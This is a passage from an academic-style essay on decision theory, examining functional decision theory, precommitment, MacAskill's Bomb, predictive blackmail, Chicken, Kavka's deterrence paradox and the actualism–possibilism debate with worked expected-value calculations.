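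### Whether she was implicitly precommitted

One could say that a victim who refuses on these grounds was implicitly precommitted, because she was always going to refuse and a good enough predictor could have known it.

The obvious reply is that she did nothing before the letter came, and may never have thought about blackmail until then. Her options are the same as anyone else's, and she has set up nothing outside herself, so by Elster's test she hasn't precommitted. Similarly, someone who would have bought fire insurance if a salesman had called isn't implicitly insured, and won't receive a payout if her house burns down.

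An insurer pays only people who have signed a policy, but a blackmailer responds to what the victim would do, whatever her reason. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of Newcomb's predictor, who rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. The victim's disposition can therefore protect her as well as a precommitment would. Calling it a precommitment still seems a mistake, because by the same reasoning any predictable behaviour that turned out to be useful would be an implicit precommitment. A man who never opens his post out of laziness would count as having precommitted, since he is just as safe from blackmail by letter.

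Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Precommitting takes foresight and sometimes money, and they see no reason why an agent should have to do it to get the benefit.

A causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to precommit and still reject the conclusion. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. Binding oneself before the prediction can be rational because it makes the million likely to be there. An agent bound in this way will one-box, but she won't have decided to, and Schwarz doesn't think anyone can rationally decide to one-box. By the time the woman faces the boxes, the prediction has been made, and binding herself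 can no longer make the million more likely to be there.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a correct theory should justify its own use. Causal decision theory implies that its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind, if they can, but keep using it for those already under way. Some causal decision theorists accept this and think it can be rational to make oneself into someone who will later act irrationally, much as Schelling thought it could be useful to be obstinate.

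In some cases, no earlier act could have helped. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is made before the agent is born. Nothing the agent did could have caused the million to be in the box, so even a causal decision theorist who could bind herself would see no point in binding herself to one-box. Functional decision theory still requires her to take one box. Saying that she acts "as she would have bound herself to act" can then mean only that one-boxing looks best to someone who compares policies as if the prediction had not yet been made.

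### MacAskill's Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which the better policy leads to a horrible act. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to see which box she would choose. If the predictor expected her to take Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. Otherwise, both boxes were empty. The predictor was wrong only once in $10^{24}$ cases, and left a note saying that she had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The woman has a happy life ahead of her, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

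Suppose that dying would be as bad for her as losing $V$ dollars. If her policy is to take Left, the predictor will nearly always foresee it and leave Left empty, so the policy costs her $V/10^{24}$ on average. If her policy is to take Right, there will nearly always be a bomb in Left, and she will pay the $100. Left is the better policy when

$$\frac{V}{10^{24}} < 100, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V < 10^{26}$$

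which is far more money than there is in the world.

| | Taking Left | Taking Right |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, judged before the prediction | $V/10^{24}$ | about $100 |
| Loss once she has seen the bomb | $V$ | $100 |

If $V$ is $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs her a tiny fraction of a cent. Under functional decision theory she should therefore take Left, although she can see the bomb. Causal decision theory recommends Right, as does evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. MacAskill considers functional decision theory's answer much more implausible than even the worst answers of the other two theories.

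The arithmetic applies the error rate of one in $10^{24}$ to people who would take Left. If that rate is correct for them, the predictor is far more accurate than she needs to be. With $V$ at $10 million, Left is the better policy as long as she is wrong about such people less than once in 100,000 cases. But an error rate of one in $10^{24}$ across everyone wouldn't guarantee that she meets this threshold. If hardly anyone takes Left, a predictor could earn an excellent record by writing "Right" every time and still be wrong about everyone who takes Left.

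It also matters how sure the woman was of the predictor beforehand. Let $\delta$ be the probability she gave, before seeing anything, to the predictor always writing "Right". A policy of taking Left costs her about $\delta V$, and a policy of taking Right costs about $100. With $V$ at $10 million, Right is the better policy if $\delta$ is above one in 100,000. Few people would trust a stranger's predictions enough to put $\delta$ below that, so in practice a functional decision theorist who met such a bomb would very probably take Right. MacAskill can reply that the example stipulates what she believes.

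### What the simulated woman saw

MacAskill's description leaves open what was in the Left box when the simulated woman made her choice. Consider someone who takes Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb, and compare her with someone who takes Left whatever it holds:

| What the simulation saw in Left | Average loss from always taking Left | Average loss from taking Right only if Left holds a bomb |
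|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $V/10^{24}$ | $\$100/10^{24}$ |
| A bomb | $V/10^{24}$ | about $100 |

If the simulation saw an empty box, the flexible policy is better. The simulated woman takes Left, so the predictor leaves Left empty, and the real woman takes it without paying anything. If she does see a bomb, it is there only because of an error, and her response to it had no influence on the prediction. All the theories therefore agree that she should take Right in that case.

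They disagree only if the prediction was about what she would do on seeing a bomb. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied makes this condition explicit in the case and replaces the $100 with a box that sprays glitter over the living room, which takes hours to clean up. LessWrong is an online forum where people have developed much of this theory.

If the simulation saw exactly what the woman sees, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. This may give her a reason to take Left, because if she is the simulation, taking Left hurts nobody and saves the real woman $100. But that matters to her only if she cares about the real woman. If she cares only about whoever is now looking at the bomb, she should take Right, which is safe in both cases. The argument also fails if the predictor can work out her choice without creating anyone who has experiences.

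### Judging the policy or the act

MacAskill uses Bomb to argue that functional decision theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would bring should choose the act that is best for it. The agent doesn't need expected utilities because it has no uncertainty to average over. The woman in Bomb knows that taking Left will kill her and taking Right will cost her $100, and he thinks any plausible theory must recommend Right.

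*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that someone who takes Left almost never gets into this situation. It quotes a comment that compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed, when we should judge them by what they knew when they boarded. The comparison is weak because the passengers chose before they knew about the crash, whereas the woman is choosing with the bomb in front of her. Anyone defending her has to argue that we should judge a choice from an earlier point of view even if the agent now knows better.

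The strongest support for this comes from what Guaranteed Payoffs implies elsewhere. The traveller in the city is also certain what each act would bring, so the principle tells him to keep his $1,000. A traveller who is known to live by it will die in the desert. Or suppose a good predictor offers a bet on a coin, in which a woman wins $200 on heads and owes $100 on tails. The predictor can't force her to pay, and will pay her on heads only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The bet is worth

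$$0.5 \times 200 - 0.5 \times 100 = 50$$

dollars on average to someone who would pay, and nothing to someone who wouldn't. When the coin lands tails, Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to keep her $100, so people who follow the principle get nothing from the bet.

A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* goes further and argues that the woman in Bomb can't assume her situation is real. The predictor has to work out what she would do on seeing a bomb, even if no bomb ever exists, so her seeing one may be only a step in the predictor's calculation. Choosing Left then makes it almost certain that she never actually faces the bomb. Another commenter objects that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition. If the predictor were infallible, nobody who would take Left could really face the bomb. But MacAskill's predictor is fallible, so a few people who take Left do burn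 to death, and it is fair to ask whether they chose well.

MacAskill thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion for right acts from a good procedure to follow. A utilitarian might do best by almost never lying, even though the occasional lie would be right by her own criterion. Likewise, functional decision theory could be a good procedure, but that wouldn't show that each act it produces is rational. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* more or less accepts this description. It seeks a theory that brings an agent the most utility over its lifetime, even if some of the resulting acts look strange.

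The woman still has to pick a box. Gauthier's test offers a way to distinguish her from the traveller. He passes because carrying out his plan still leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. She fails because her policy of taking Left has brought her nothing, and following it now will kill her. Someone using this test could therefore pay the driver for a benefit already received and still take Right in Bomb.

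The same test would make the blackmail victim pay, because her policy of refusing has also failed by the time she holds the letter. Blackmailers who could predict this would have reason to write to her. People who want to refuse blackmail but take Right in Bomb therefore need some other distinction. They might point out that the blackmailer is an enemy who profits when people give in, while the dead predictor gains nothing from the $100. That would be a good reason to care about blackmail, but functional decision theory doesn't use it to distinguish the two cases.

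### Whether such agents do better

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, a version of which he had refereed for a philosophy journal. He lowers the blackmailer's price to $1 and supposes that the victim has done something that would ruin them if it came out, that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that nothing like this will ever happen to the victim again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may rarely get blackmailed, but this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

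If ruin is valued at $1 million, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. The example therefore requires a remarkably accurate blackmailer, and in ordinary life a functional decision theorist would pay the dollar. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

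His second objection is to the claim that functional decision theorists do better. Among people who are holding the blackmailer's letter, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Refusers can do better over a whole lifetime, because they receive fewer letters, but this depends on whom they meet. To show this, Schwarz invented Newcomb's Revenge. An agent again has a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one. This time a demon has put $1 million in the opaque box if the agent *would two-box in Newcomb's original problem*, and nothing if the agent would one-box there. Everybody should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since the demon doesn't care what they do in it. If the predictor and the demon are never wrong, the results are:

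| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Result in Newcomb's problem | Result in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Being a one-boxer gains an agent $999,000 in Newcomb's problem but costs it $1 million in Newcomb's Revenge. So being a one-boxer is good for an agent only if it expects to face the original problem more often than the revenge.

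Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this kind of example by claiming superiority only in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Newcomb's Revenge instead punishes people for what they would do in a different problem. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz doesn't see why Newcomb's Revenge is less fair than Newcomb's Problem, since in each a demon gives a million to people with a disposition it happens to like. A commenter on his post replied that people often reward one another for being trustworthy but hardly ever punish it. This seems right, and it is a good reason to want to be trustworthy, but it depends on the people one is likely to meet, which a theory of rational choice can't guarantee.

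In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So he has the child. He couldn't have made the commitment he is honouring, because it would have had to bind his father.

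Critics also complain that the theory is unfinished. To compare paying with refusing, the blackmail victim has to suppose that her decision procedure gives an answer it doesn't in fact give. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, she is supposing something mathematically false, like 6,288 + 1,048 being 3,159. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the blackmailer writes to her and that he doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproven claims that may turn out to be impossible, but they call the lack of a good account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, concludes that the theory is too vague to recommend anything and that the recommendations it is supposed to give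 are implausible.

Schwarz thinks a simpler way to make an agent resist blackmail is to change what it wants. Suppose the victim is so proud that giving in would be as bad for her as losing $2 million. She prefers to refuse even after the blackmail letter arrives, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. She can be an ordinary causal decision theorist. An observer could tell her apart from a functional decision theorist by watching how each responds to a threat sent to everyone in the telephone book. The proud woman still refuses, but the functional decision theorist pays because refusing gives no protection against such a threat.

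### Which earlier self to ask

A real precommitment has a date and definite content. Ulysses, for example, gave his crew particular orders on a particular day. A commitment that nobody made has no date or definite content, so a theory that relies on one must specify who would have made it and what that person would have known.

Meacham's theory, on which an agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the outset, gives an exact answer. Schwarz calls it cohesive expected utility theory, and Meacham's 2009 draft has "committal" instead. Let $s$ be a strategy that picks an act for every decision problem the agent could face. The value of the strategy is

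$$\text{CoEU}(s) = \sum_{w} c_0(w : s)\, u_0(w)$$

Here $w$ runs over the ways the world could turn out, $u_0(w)$ is how much the agent initially valued $w$, and $c_0(w : s)$ is how likely it initially thought $w$ would be if it followed $s$. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that strategy prescribes for its present situation. It can still respond to what it has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for good and bad news. But it never uses the news to re-evaluate the strategies.

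Meacham points out that the theory requires no willpower, plans, foresight or actual commitment. Resolute choice, by contrast, requires someone to adopt a plan before she can stick to it. Taken literally, though, the theory can require people to act on preferences they had when they were very young. Mark, who finds girls "yucky" at 11, would have to act on that preference at 30. Meacham offers a variant that uses the agent's present values and its best guess about what it might originally have believed. He also mentions using the beliefs a person ought to have before getting any evidence. In some cases these versions will give different answers about whether the agent "would have" committed itself to a given refusal.

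Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance against a blackmailer who can predict. Schmied therefore suggests committing now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He calls this "the great commitment" and thinks that people who make it will do just what functional decision theorists do. They needn't believe that they can influence the past. They pay the driver because they once committed themselves, and they can still think that it would be more rational to walk away. Schmied presents this mainly as a way to make functional decision theory easier to accept. He doubts that it succeeds in the end, because he thinks nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside.

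The great commitment is at least made at a particular time. But by Elster's test it is only a decision to decide, since nothing outside the person holds them to it. Schmied compares it to telling oneself to get up early, which often works. But people also oversleep, and nobody has shown that such a decision could make someone walk into a fire. Schmied allows that this is an empirical question. In his version of Bomb, the narrator lunges for the safe box and finds that he can't bring himself to take it. If that is what happens, the commitment has come to work like the aversion of the mother in Frankfurt's example, who couldn't give up her child.

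The great commitment also doesn't cover quite the same cases. A causal decision theorist would make it only for its effects, and it can't affect predictions that someone has already made. If the predictor in Bomb died before the woman made her commitment, a causal decision theorist has no reason to include that prediction in it. Schmied replies that nobody has been predicting people accurately enough for this to matter in practice. He also calls the commitment tautologically good, but this is true only because he leaves its content open. Newcomb's Revenge shows that working out which commitment would have been good can require knowing which demons exist.

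An early commitment may also rest on ignorance, as in commitment races. Suppose the traveller committed to paying any driver who rescues him, without considering drivers who slash people's tyres to rescue them. In the city he learns that his driver did exactly that. Had he considered such drivers, he would have made an exception, because paying them encourages them. So it seems sensible for him to do what he would have committed to if he had known about tyre-slashers. But when he works out what he would have committed to, he can't include everything he knows now. If he had known that the driver was going to rescue him in any case, he wouldn't have committed to paying, and the whole benefit of the policy would be lost.

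In 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin tried to let updateless agents learn a little, so that they aren't stuck with uninformed commitments. Schmied thinks this attempt probably doesn't work. The traveller's case suggests why this is difficult. Information about what sorts of drivers exist should change his policy, while information about how things turned out for him shouldn't, and a single discovery can provide both. He learns from the slashed tyres something about drivers in general, and also that he has been unlucky with this one.

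### What the earlier checks reveal

The blackmail victim isn't bound by anything she did beforehand, but she still won't pay. She doesn't even have a resolution, unless she has made something like Schmied's commitment. Her refusal depends entirely on how she reasons when the letter comes, so an observer who asked only what she had done beforehand might wrongly expect her to pay.

She can explain her choice when asked. She has considered paying and rejected it, so she isn't refusing to consider it. She can also say what would change her mind, such as evidence that the blackmailer makes more mistakes than she thought. Yudkowsky and Soares add that someone who chooses this way never expects to be worse off for learning something, so she has no motive to leave the letter unopened.

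Experiments that offer people a chance to bind themselves would misjudge her. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet the blackmailer would pay up to $1,000 beforehand for a device that visibly stopped her from giving in. The functional decision theorist would pay nothing, because she expects to refuse without it. She might even want money to accept it. If there is a 1% chance that the next blackmailer threatens everyone without predicting, being able to pay is worth

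$$0.01 \times (1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000) = 9{,}990$$

dollars to her. The proud woman, who would refuse that blackmailer too, would give up the option for nothing.

Judged by her payoffs, her refusal isn't subgame perfect, because once she has the letter, she would lose less by paying. A blackmailer therefore needs evidence of how she makes decisions before relying on her refusal. Announcing that she follows functional decision theory would help little, since a causal decision theorist would gladly announce the same thing if it kept blackmailers away. The stories assume a predictor who can tell the difference. Without one, a stranger has little to go on except her record, and a victim who refuses to protect her record has an ordinary reason to refuse.

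The woman who takes Left in Bomb is the hardest case to classify. If her policy covered what to do on seeing a bomb, then by her own earlier standards seeing one is no reason to reopen the question, and she isn't stubborn to refuse the Right box. But the policy was good only if she was almost certain that she could trust the predictor. If she valued her life at $10 million and thought there was even a 1 in 100,000 chance that she couldn't trust it, then by her own calculation she should have taken Right. She would be stubborn if she still took Left because she thinks of herself as someone who never goes back on a policy.

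## Working out what refusing the safe option commits the agent to

The woman in Bomb must take one of two boxes and can see that Left holds the bomb, so by refusing Right she chooses to burn. People often draw the same inference in other cases. They say that a driver who refuses to swerve has committed herself to a crash, or that a government that refuses to disarm has committed itself to nuclear war. The inference works only if four things are true:

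1. The safe option and the harmful one are the only options.
2. The agent knows this.
3. The refusal will hold until it is too late to take the safe option.
4. The harm follows from the refusal alone, whatever other people do and however chance events turn out.

*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) has an example that can show what goes wrong when one of these is missing. A hiker called Jane has reached a raging creek. She can ford it, look upstream for an easier crossing, or turn back. Suppose that turning back is safe, that she could drown if she fords the creek here, and that she says she won't turn back.

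As the case stands, she hasn't committed herself to fording the creek here, because she can still go upstream. This is easy to miss if her choice is described as "turn back or don't". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) calls a similar mistake the lumping problem. A man can go to work, gamble at home, or kill someone at home, and if he doesn't gamble, he will in fact kill someone. He seems to be required to gamble if his choice is described as gambling or not gambling. But he could go to work, which would be better. If he refuses to gamble, we can predict a death, but only because he will also refuse to go to work.

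Now suppose there is no easier crossing, but Jane thinks there is a bridge a mile upstream. She refuses to turn back and sets off to find it. Fording the creek is in fact the only alternative to turning back, but she hasn't chosen it. When she finds no bridge, she will have to decide again, and she may well go home.

Even if she knows there is no bridge, her refusal may not last. She might wade in up to her knees, feel the current, and turn round. A rope or a forfeit could stop her from turning back, but she has only announced that she won't.

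Finally, she may stick to her refusal, ford the creek, and get across. If one hiker in five drowns there, she has committed herself to a one in five chance of drowning, which is a serious risk but not a certainty.

"Committed to the harm" can also mean three things. It can mean that the refusal will result in the harm, whether or not the agent knows it. If a dam is about to burst and drown everyone who doesn't turn back, Jane's refusal to turn back will kill her even if she has never heard of the dam. It can mean that she chose the harm, which is true only if she knew what her refusal would lead to. Or it can mean that she intends the harm, so drowning is part of what she is trying to bring about. The four premises together are enough to show that she chose the harm, but not that she intends it.

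### What the driver in Chicken has accepted

Suppose that neither driver can brake in time, so each can only swerve or go straight. With the payoffs used so far, going straight is the better choice only if the probability $q$ that the other driver swerves is greater than 0.9.

| Chance that the other driver swerves | Value of going straight | Value of swerving | Chance of a crash if she goes straight |
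|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -10 | -1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | -4.5 | -0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | -0.1 | -0.1 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | -0.05 | 5% |

A driver who refuses to swerve because she is 95% sure her opponent will has committed herself to going straight, if her refusal holds. She has also accepted a 5% chance of a crash. She hasn't committed herself to crashing, because that also requires her opponent to go straight, which she doesn't control.

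The threshold depends on how bad the crash would be. If it would cost her $C$ instead of 10, she needs

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{C}$$

so if a crash is 1,000 times as bad for her as swerving, she must be more than 99.9% sure that the other driver will give way. Few people could reasonably be that sure of a stranger. A driver who refuses to swerve in a contest that could kill her may have excellent information, or may mind dying less than most people do. But she may also have left the crash out of her deliberation, and asking her what she thinks the odds are would be a quick way to find out.

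The same refusal can commit her to more as the cars get closer. Suppose that halfway down the road she sees the other driver's steering wheel fly out of his window. The chance that he will swerve drops to zero. If she knows she can still turn and keeps refusing until it is too late, all four premises are true and she has chosen the crash.

It would be different if she had thrown out her own wheel at the start, when she was 95% sure he would swerve, and only then discovered that he had no wheel either. She could no longer steer, so she wouldn't be choosing to crash. She would have chosen a 5% risk of crashing earlier. We could still criticise her for taking that risk, but we should judge it by the odds she had then.

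### Choosing a harm without intending it

The driver in the earlier example still has her steering wheel, knows that the other car can't turn, and goes straight anyway. Does she intend to crash?

Bratman's 1987 book on intention examines this kind of question with two bomber pilots, in a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Terror Bomber kills children to terrorise the enemy's population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber destroys a munitions plant for the same ultimate purpose, knowing that the bombs will also kill the children. He has thought hard about their deaths, but they are a side effect that does nothing to help his plan succeed. Most people would say that only Terror Bomber intends to kill the children.

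Bratman saw a difficulty with this, which he called the problem of the package deal. Strategic Bomber compared whole outcomes, not just the destruction of the plant, and he chose the one that includes both a ruined plant and dead children. If people intend whatever they choose, he intends to kill the children, and the two pilots no longer differ in what they intend.

One can avoid this conclusion by denying that Strategic Bomber chose the deaths, or by denying that people intend everything they choose. Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* explains that Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz deny the first claim and Bratman denies the second. Rozeboom objects to Harman and Goetz that a decision should be the conclusion of the agent's deliberation, and Strategic Bomber did deliberate about the children. Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* (2023) suggests that an agent always intends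 to do one thing rather than another. If so, one has to say what the alternative is before asking whether the driver intends to crash.

Bratman's answer seems the most useful one for judging a refusal, because he says what an intention does that a choice need not do. Someone who intends a result looks for means to it, rules out plans that conflict with it, and keeps track of whether she is succeeding so that she can adjust what she does. These marks distinguish the driver who refuses to swerve from someone who is trying to ram the other car:

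| | A driver who intends to crash | A driver who only refuses to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for means | works out where and how fast to hit him | gives no thought to how to hit him |
| Ruling out conflicting plans | won't sound her horn in case he manages to stop | may sound her horn and hope that he manages to stop |
| Keeping track of success | steers after him if his car slides off the road | is relieved if his car slides off the road |

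An observer can use this as a test by looking for a way to prevent the harm that doesn't require the agent to take the safe option. If a farmer offers to drag the other car off the road with his tractor, a driver who only refuses to swerve should welcome the offer, while one who intends to crash will reject it.

The driver is still responsible for the crash even though she didn't intend it. Strategic Bomber knew the children would die and went ahead, so he has to justify their deaths, and he can't do that by saying he would have been glad if they had survived. The driver can truthfully say that she intended only to go straight, but she still chose a crash that she could have avoided at a loss of 1.

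### Threatening harm in order to prevent it

An agent that makes a threat may plan to do something terrible so that it never has to do it. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nuclear power that can reliably prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate. It thinks the threat will work if it intends to retaliate, but fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. It also knows that retaliating after an attack would be wrong, because many millions of innocent people would die and the fallout might destroy the human race.

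Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it correctly and reasonably believes that:

- to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs;
- this intention would very likely prevent the offence;
- both harms are very large, and the threatened harm is no greater than the offence or roughly equal to it;
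- if the offence occurred, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Deterrence depends on what the other side believes, so a successful bluff works as well as a real intention to retaliate. Kavka thinks bluffing will usually be promising enough that cases requiring a real intention are rare in practice. To see how convincing the bluff has to be, suppose that an attack would kill 10 million people and retaliation another 10 million. The enemy has a 50% chance of attacking if it knows there will be no retaliation and a 1% chance if it expects retaliation.

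| Policy | Chance of an attack | Deaths to expect on average |
|---|---|---|
| Openly rule out retaliation | 50% | 5,000,000 |
| Sincerely intend to retaliate | 1% | 200,000 |
| Bluff without discovery | 1% | 100,000 |

A bluff that nobody discovers is the best of these, because if the attack comes, the nation doesn't retaliate. But if the enemy has a probability $d$ of discovering it, the average number of deaths is

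$$5{,}000{,}000\,d + 100{,}000\,(1-d)$$

which is more than 200,000 once $d$ is above about 2%. With these numbers, a government that can't keep a secret does better to mean what it says.

Most moral philosophers have accepted, at least implicitly, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka calls this the Wrongful Intentions Principle. The principle seems just as true of conditional intentions. A man who intends to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him is hardly any better if the neighbour happens to stay polite. Kavka reports that Anthony Kenny and others used the principle to argue that nuclear deterrence is immoral.

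Kavka replies that the principle is based only on the act someone intends, which is reasonable when an intention matters only because it leads to that act. But a deterrent intention also changes what the enemy does, and if it works, it prevents the circumstances in which the nation would act on it. The angry neighbour isn't trying to discourage insults, whereas the nation may have no desire to retaliate. In the example, forming the intention saves 4.8 million lives on average and carries a 1% risk of doing something dreadful. Kavka concludes that it would be right to form the intention, although it would be wrong to act on it. His argument assumes that when so much is at stake, one should do what has the best expected results, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to take such a risk can reject the argument.

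Not every defender of deterrence faces this problem. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, separates people who think some uses of nuclear weapons may be legitimate from people who defend having the weapons but agree that no use would be legitimate. The first group can limit their intentions to acts they think permissible. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, likewise warns against assuming that every case of deterrence is paradoxical. In the paradoxical cases, though, he sides with Kavka against Gauthier, who had argued that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is rational to act on it.

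Even if it is right to form the intention to retaliate, a good person may be unable to do it. She knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If she doesn't treat them as conclusive, she isn't good, and if she does but is still disposed to retaliate, she isn't rational. She can promise herself to retaliate, but Kavka counts this as only an attempt to form the intention. He describes her as "a captive in the prison of [her] own virtue". A vengeful person, who would retaliate however much it harmed others, doesn't have this difficulty.

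She could hand control to a vengeful officer or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If neither is available, Kavka suggests that she could try to make herself into someone who would retaliate, for example through a programme of re-education. He therefore concludes that it can be right for a good person to corrupt herself. Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, because someone whose action is justified keeps her integrity. Kavka answers that the good person does nothing wrong when she starts the process, but expects it to leave her a worse person.

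The woman who trains herself to retaliate also takes a different kind of risk from someone who speeds to a hospital with a sick passenger. The driver deliberately risks killing a pedestrian by accident. Her risk is like that of a mild young man who joins a violent gang. He risks *deliberately* killing someone later, because the gang may change him into a person who would.

Suppose she refuses to corrupt herself and the attack comes. We may suspect her of caring more about her own purity than about other people's lives. But her refusal alone didn't cause the attack, since the enemy also had to decide to attack. Similarly, a nation that refuses to give up its threat hasn't committed itself to nuclear war. If it is sincere, it has a conditional intention to retaliate. If it has built the automatic machine, it has made a conditional precommitment. If it is bluffing, it has committed itself to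 nothing, so bluffing would be the best policy if the nation could be sure of getting away with it.

### Whether a safe option the agent will never take is still open

The driver who sees the other wheel fly out has to decide at once. Sometimes an agent can predict a refusal long before it happens. Let the opponent be someone who never swerves, and suppose the driver is still deciding whether to accept his challenge. Declining would bring more mockery than swerving would:

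| What she does | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Accepts and swerves | -1 |
| Declines | -2 |
| Accepts and goes straight | -10 |

She can accept and she can swerve. But she knows that if she accepts, she will get angry and freely choose to go straight. Should she accept?

Philosophers usually discuss this with a case that Holly Smith published in 1978. Professor Procrastinate can agree or decline to comment on a graduate student's paper before his job talk. If she agrees and reads it, he will get a first-rate job. If she declines, he will find a less helpful reader and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't read it, he will get no job. She could read it after agreeing, but she won't.

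Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she *can* take. Actualists say that she ought to decline, because that leads to a better result given what she *would* do. Likewise, possibilists would have the driver accept and swerve, while actualists would have her decline. The dispute resembles the one between resolute and sophisticated choice, but possibilists claim that the agent ought to carry out the best plan even if she is expected to fail, not that she will carry it out.

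Possibilism can therefore give the driver an obligation to accept, although accepting will lead to the crash. Its defenders reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline if she isn't going to swerve. A friend who knows her temper should tell her to stay at home. Possibilists can agree, because giving the best advice isn't always the same as telling the truth about someone's duties. In Fred Feldman's example, a child always does the opposite of what he is told, so if hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

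The main complaint against actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme case. A murderer can kill one person today or nobody. If he kills one today, he will kill nobody tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. He could kill nobody on either day, yet actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today because he would otherwise kill ten tomorrow, which means that refusing the safe option firmly enough can make murder obligatory.

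Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter try to soften this by making obligations depend on which set of options one is considering. Among the things the murderer can do today, he ought to kill one person, but among the things he can do over both days, he ought to kill nobody, so he still violates an obligation if he kills today. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen separate a practical "ought" from moral rightness. In the practical sense, an agent with known failings sometimes ought to do something now that prevents her from doing something worse later, even though doing it is still wrong. Their distinction seems to describe the murderer better. Killing one person may be the least bad thing we can expect of him, but he can't use that to show it was permissible.

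Actualists and possibilists can agree about what the driver is able to do. In one sense she can accept and swerve, because she can accept now, and once she has accepted she will be able to swerve. In another sense she can't, because nothing she wants or intends now would make her swerve later. Smith (then publishing as Holly Goldman) originally used the first sense but later rejected it, arguing that an agent can't make practical use of advice to follow a plan that her present intentions can't ensure she will carry out. On this later view, swerving isn't an option for the driver while she is considering the challenge.

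But once she is in the car, she can swerve immediately, and actualists and possibilists agree that she should. Although her earlier prediction was a reason to stay at home, it gives her no reason to go straight.

### What counts as an option

Hedden denies that being able to do something is enough to make it an option. In his version of the creek example, Jane could get across, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for not trying. He therefore requires that an agent is able to take each of her options, that she believes she is able to, and that anyone with the same beliefs and desires would have the same options. He thinks the only theory that meets all three requirements is that her options are the decisions she can make at that moment.

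On this theory, the driver who is considering the challenge can decide to decline or to accept. She may be unable to decide to accept and swerve, since on one common view people can't decide to do what they believe they won't do. Even if she can, it is a bad decision, because she expects it not to affect what she does later. So she ought to decide to decline, and Hedden sees no further sense in which she ought to decide to accept and swerve.

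Her prediction needn't be certain. If $r$ is the probability that she would swerve after accepting, accepting is worth

$$-r - 10(1-r) = 9r - 10$$

and declining is worth $-2$, so she should accept only if $r$ is above 8/9, or about 89%. This uses her beliefs about herself in just the way the earlier calculation used her beliefs about the other driver.

Treating decisions as options also shows how refusing something differs from merely not doing it. Hedden imagines someone who would like to miss church but believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away and forgives those who oversleep. She can't decide to oversleep by accident, so she should evaluate the decision to stay away, including the punishment she expects for it. She should do this even if staying home looks better on average because a broken alarm clock would be the most likely cause.

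Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, also uses decisions to explain what an agent can do, though he isn't satisfied with treating decisions as options. On his account, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if she would make it given some possible variation of her beliefs and desires. Jane can turn back because she would do so if she were more afraid of the water, but she can't fly across because no change in her beliefs or desires would get her into the air.

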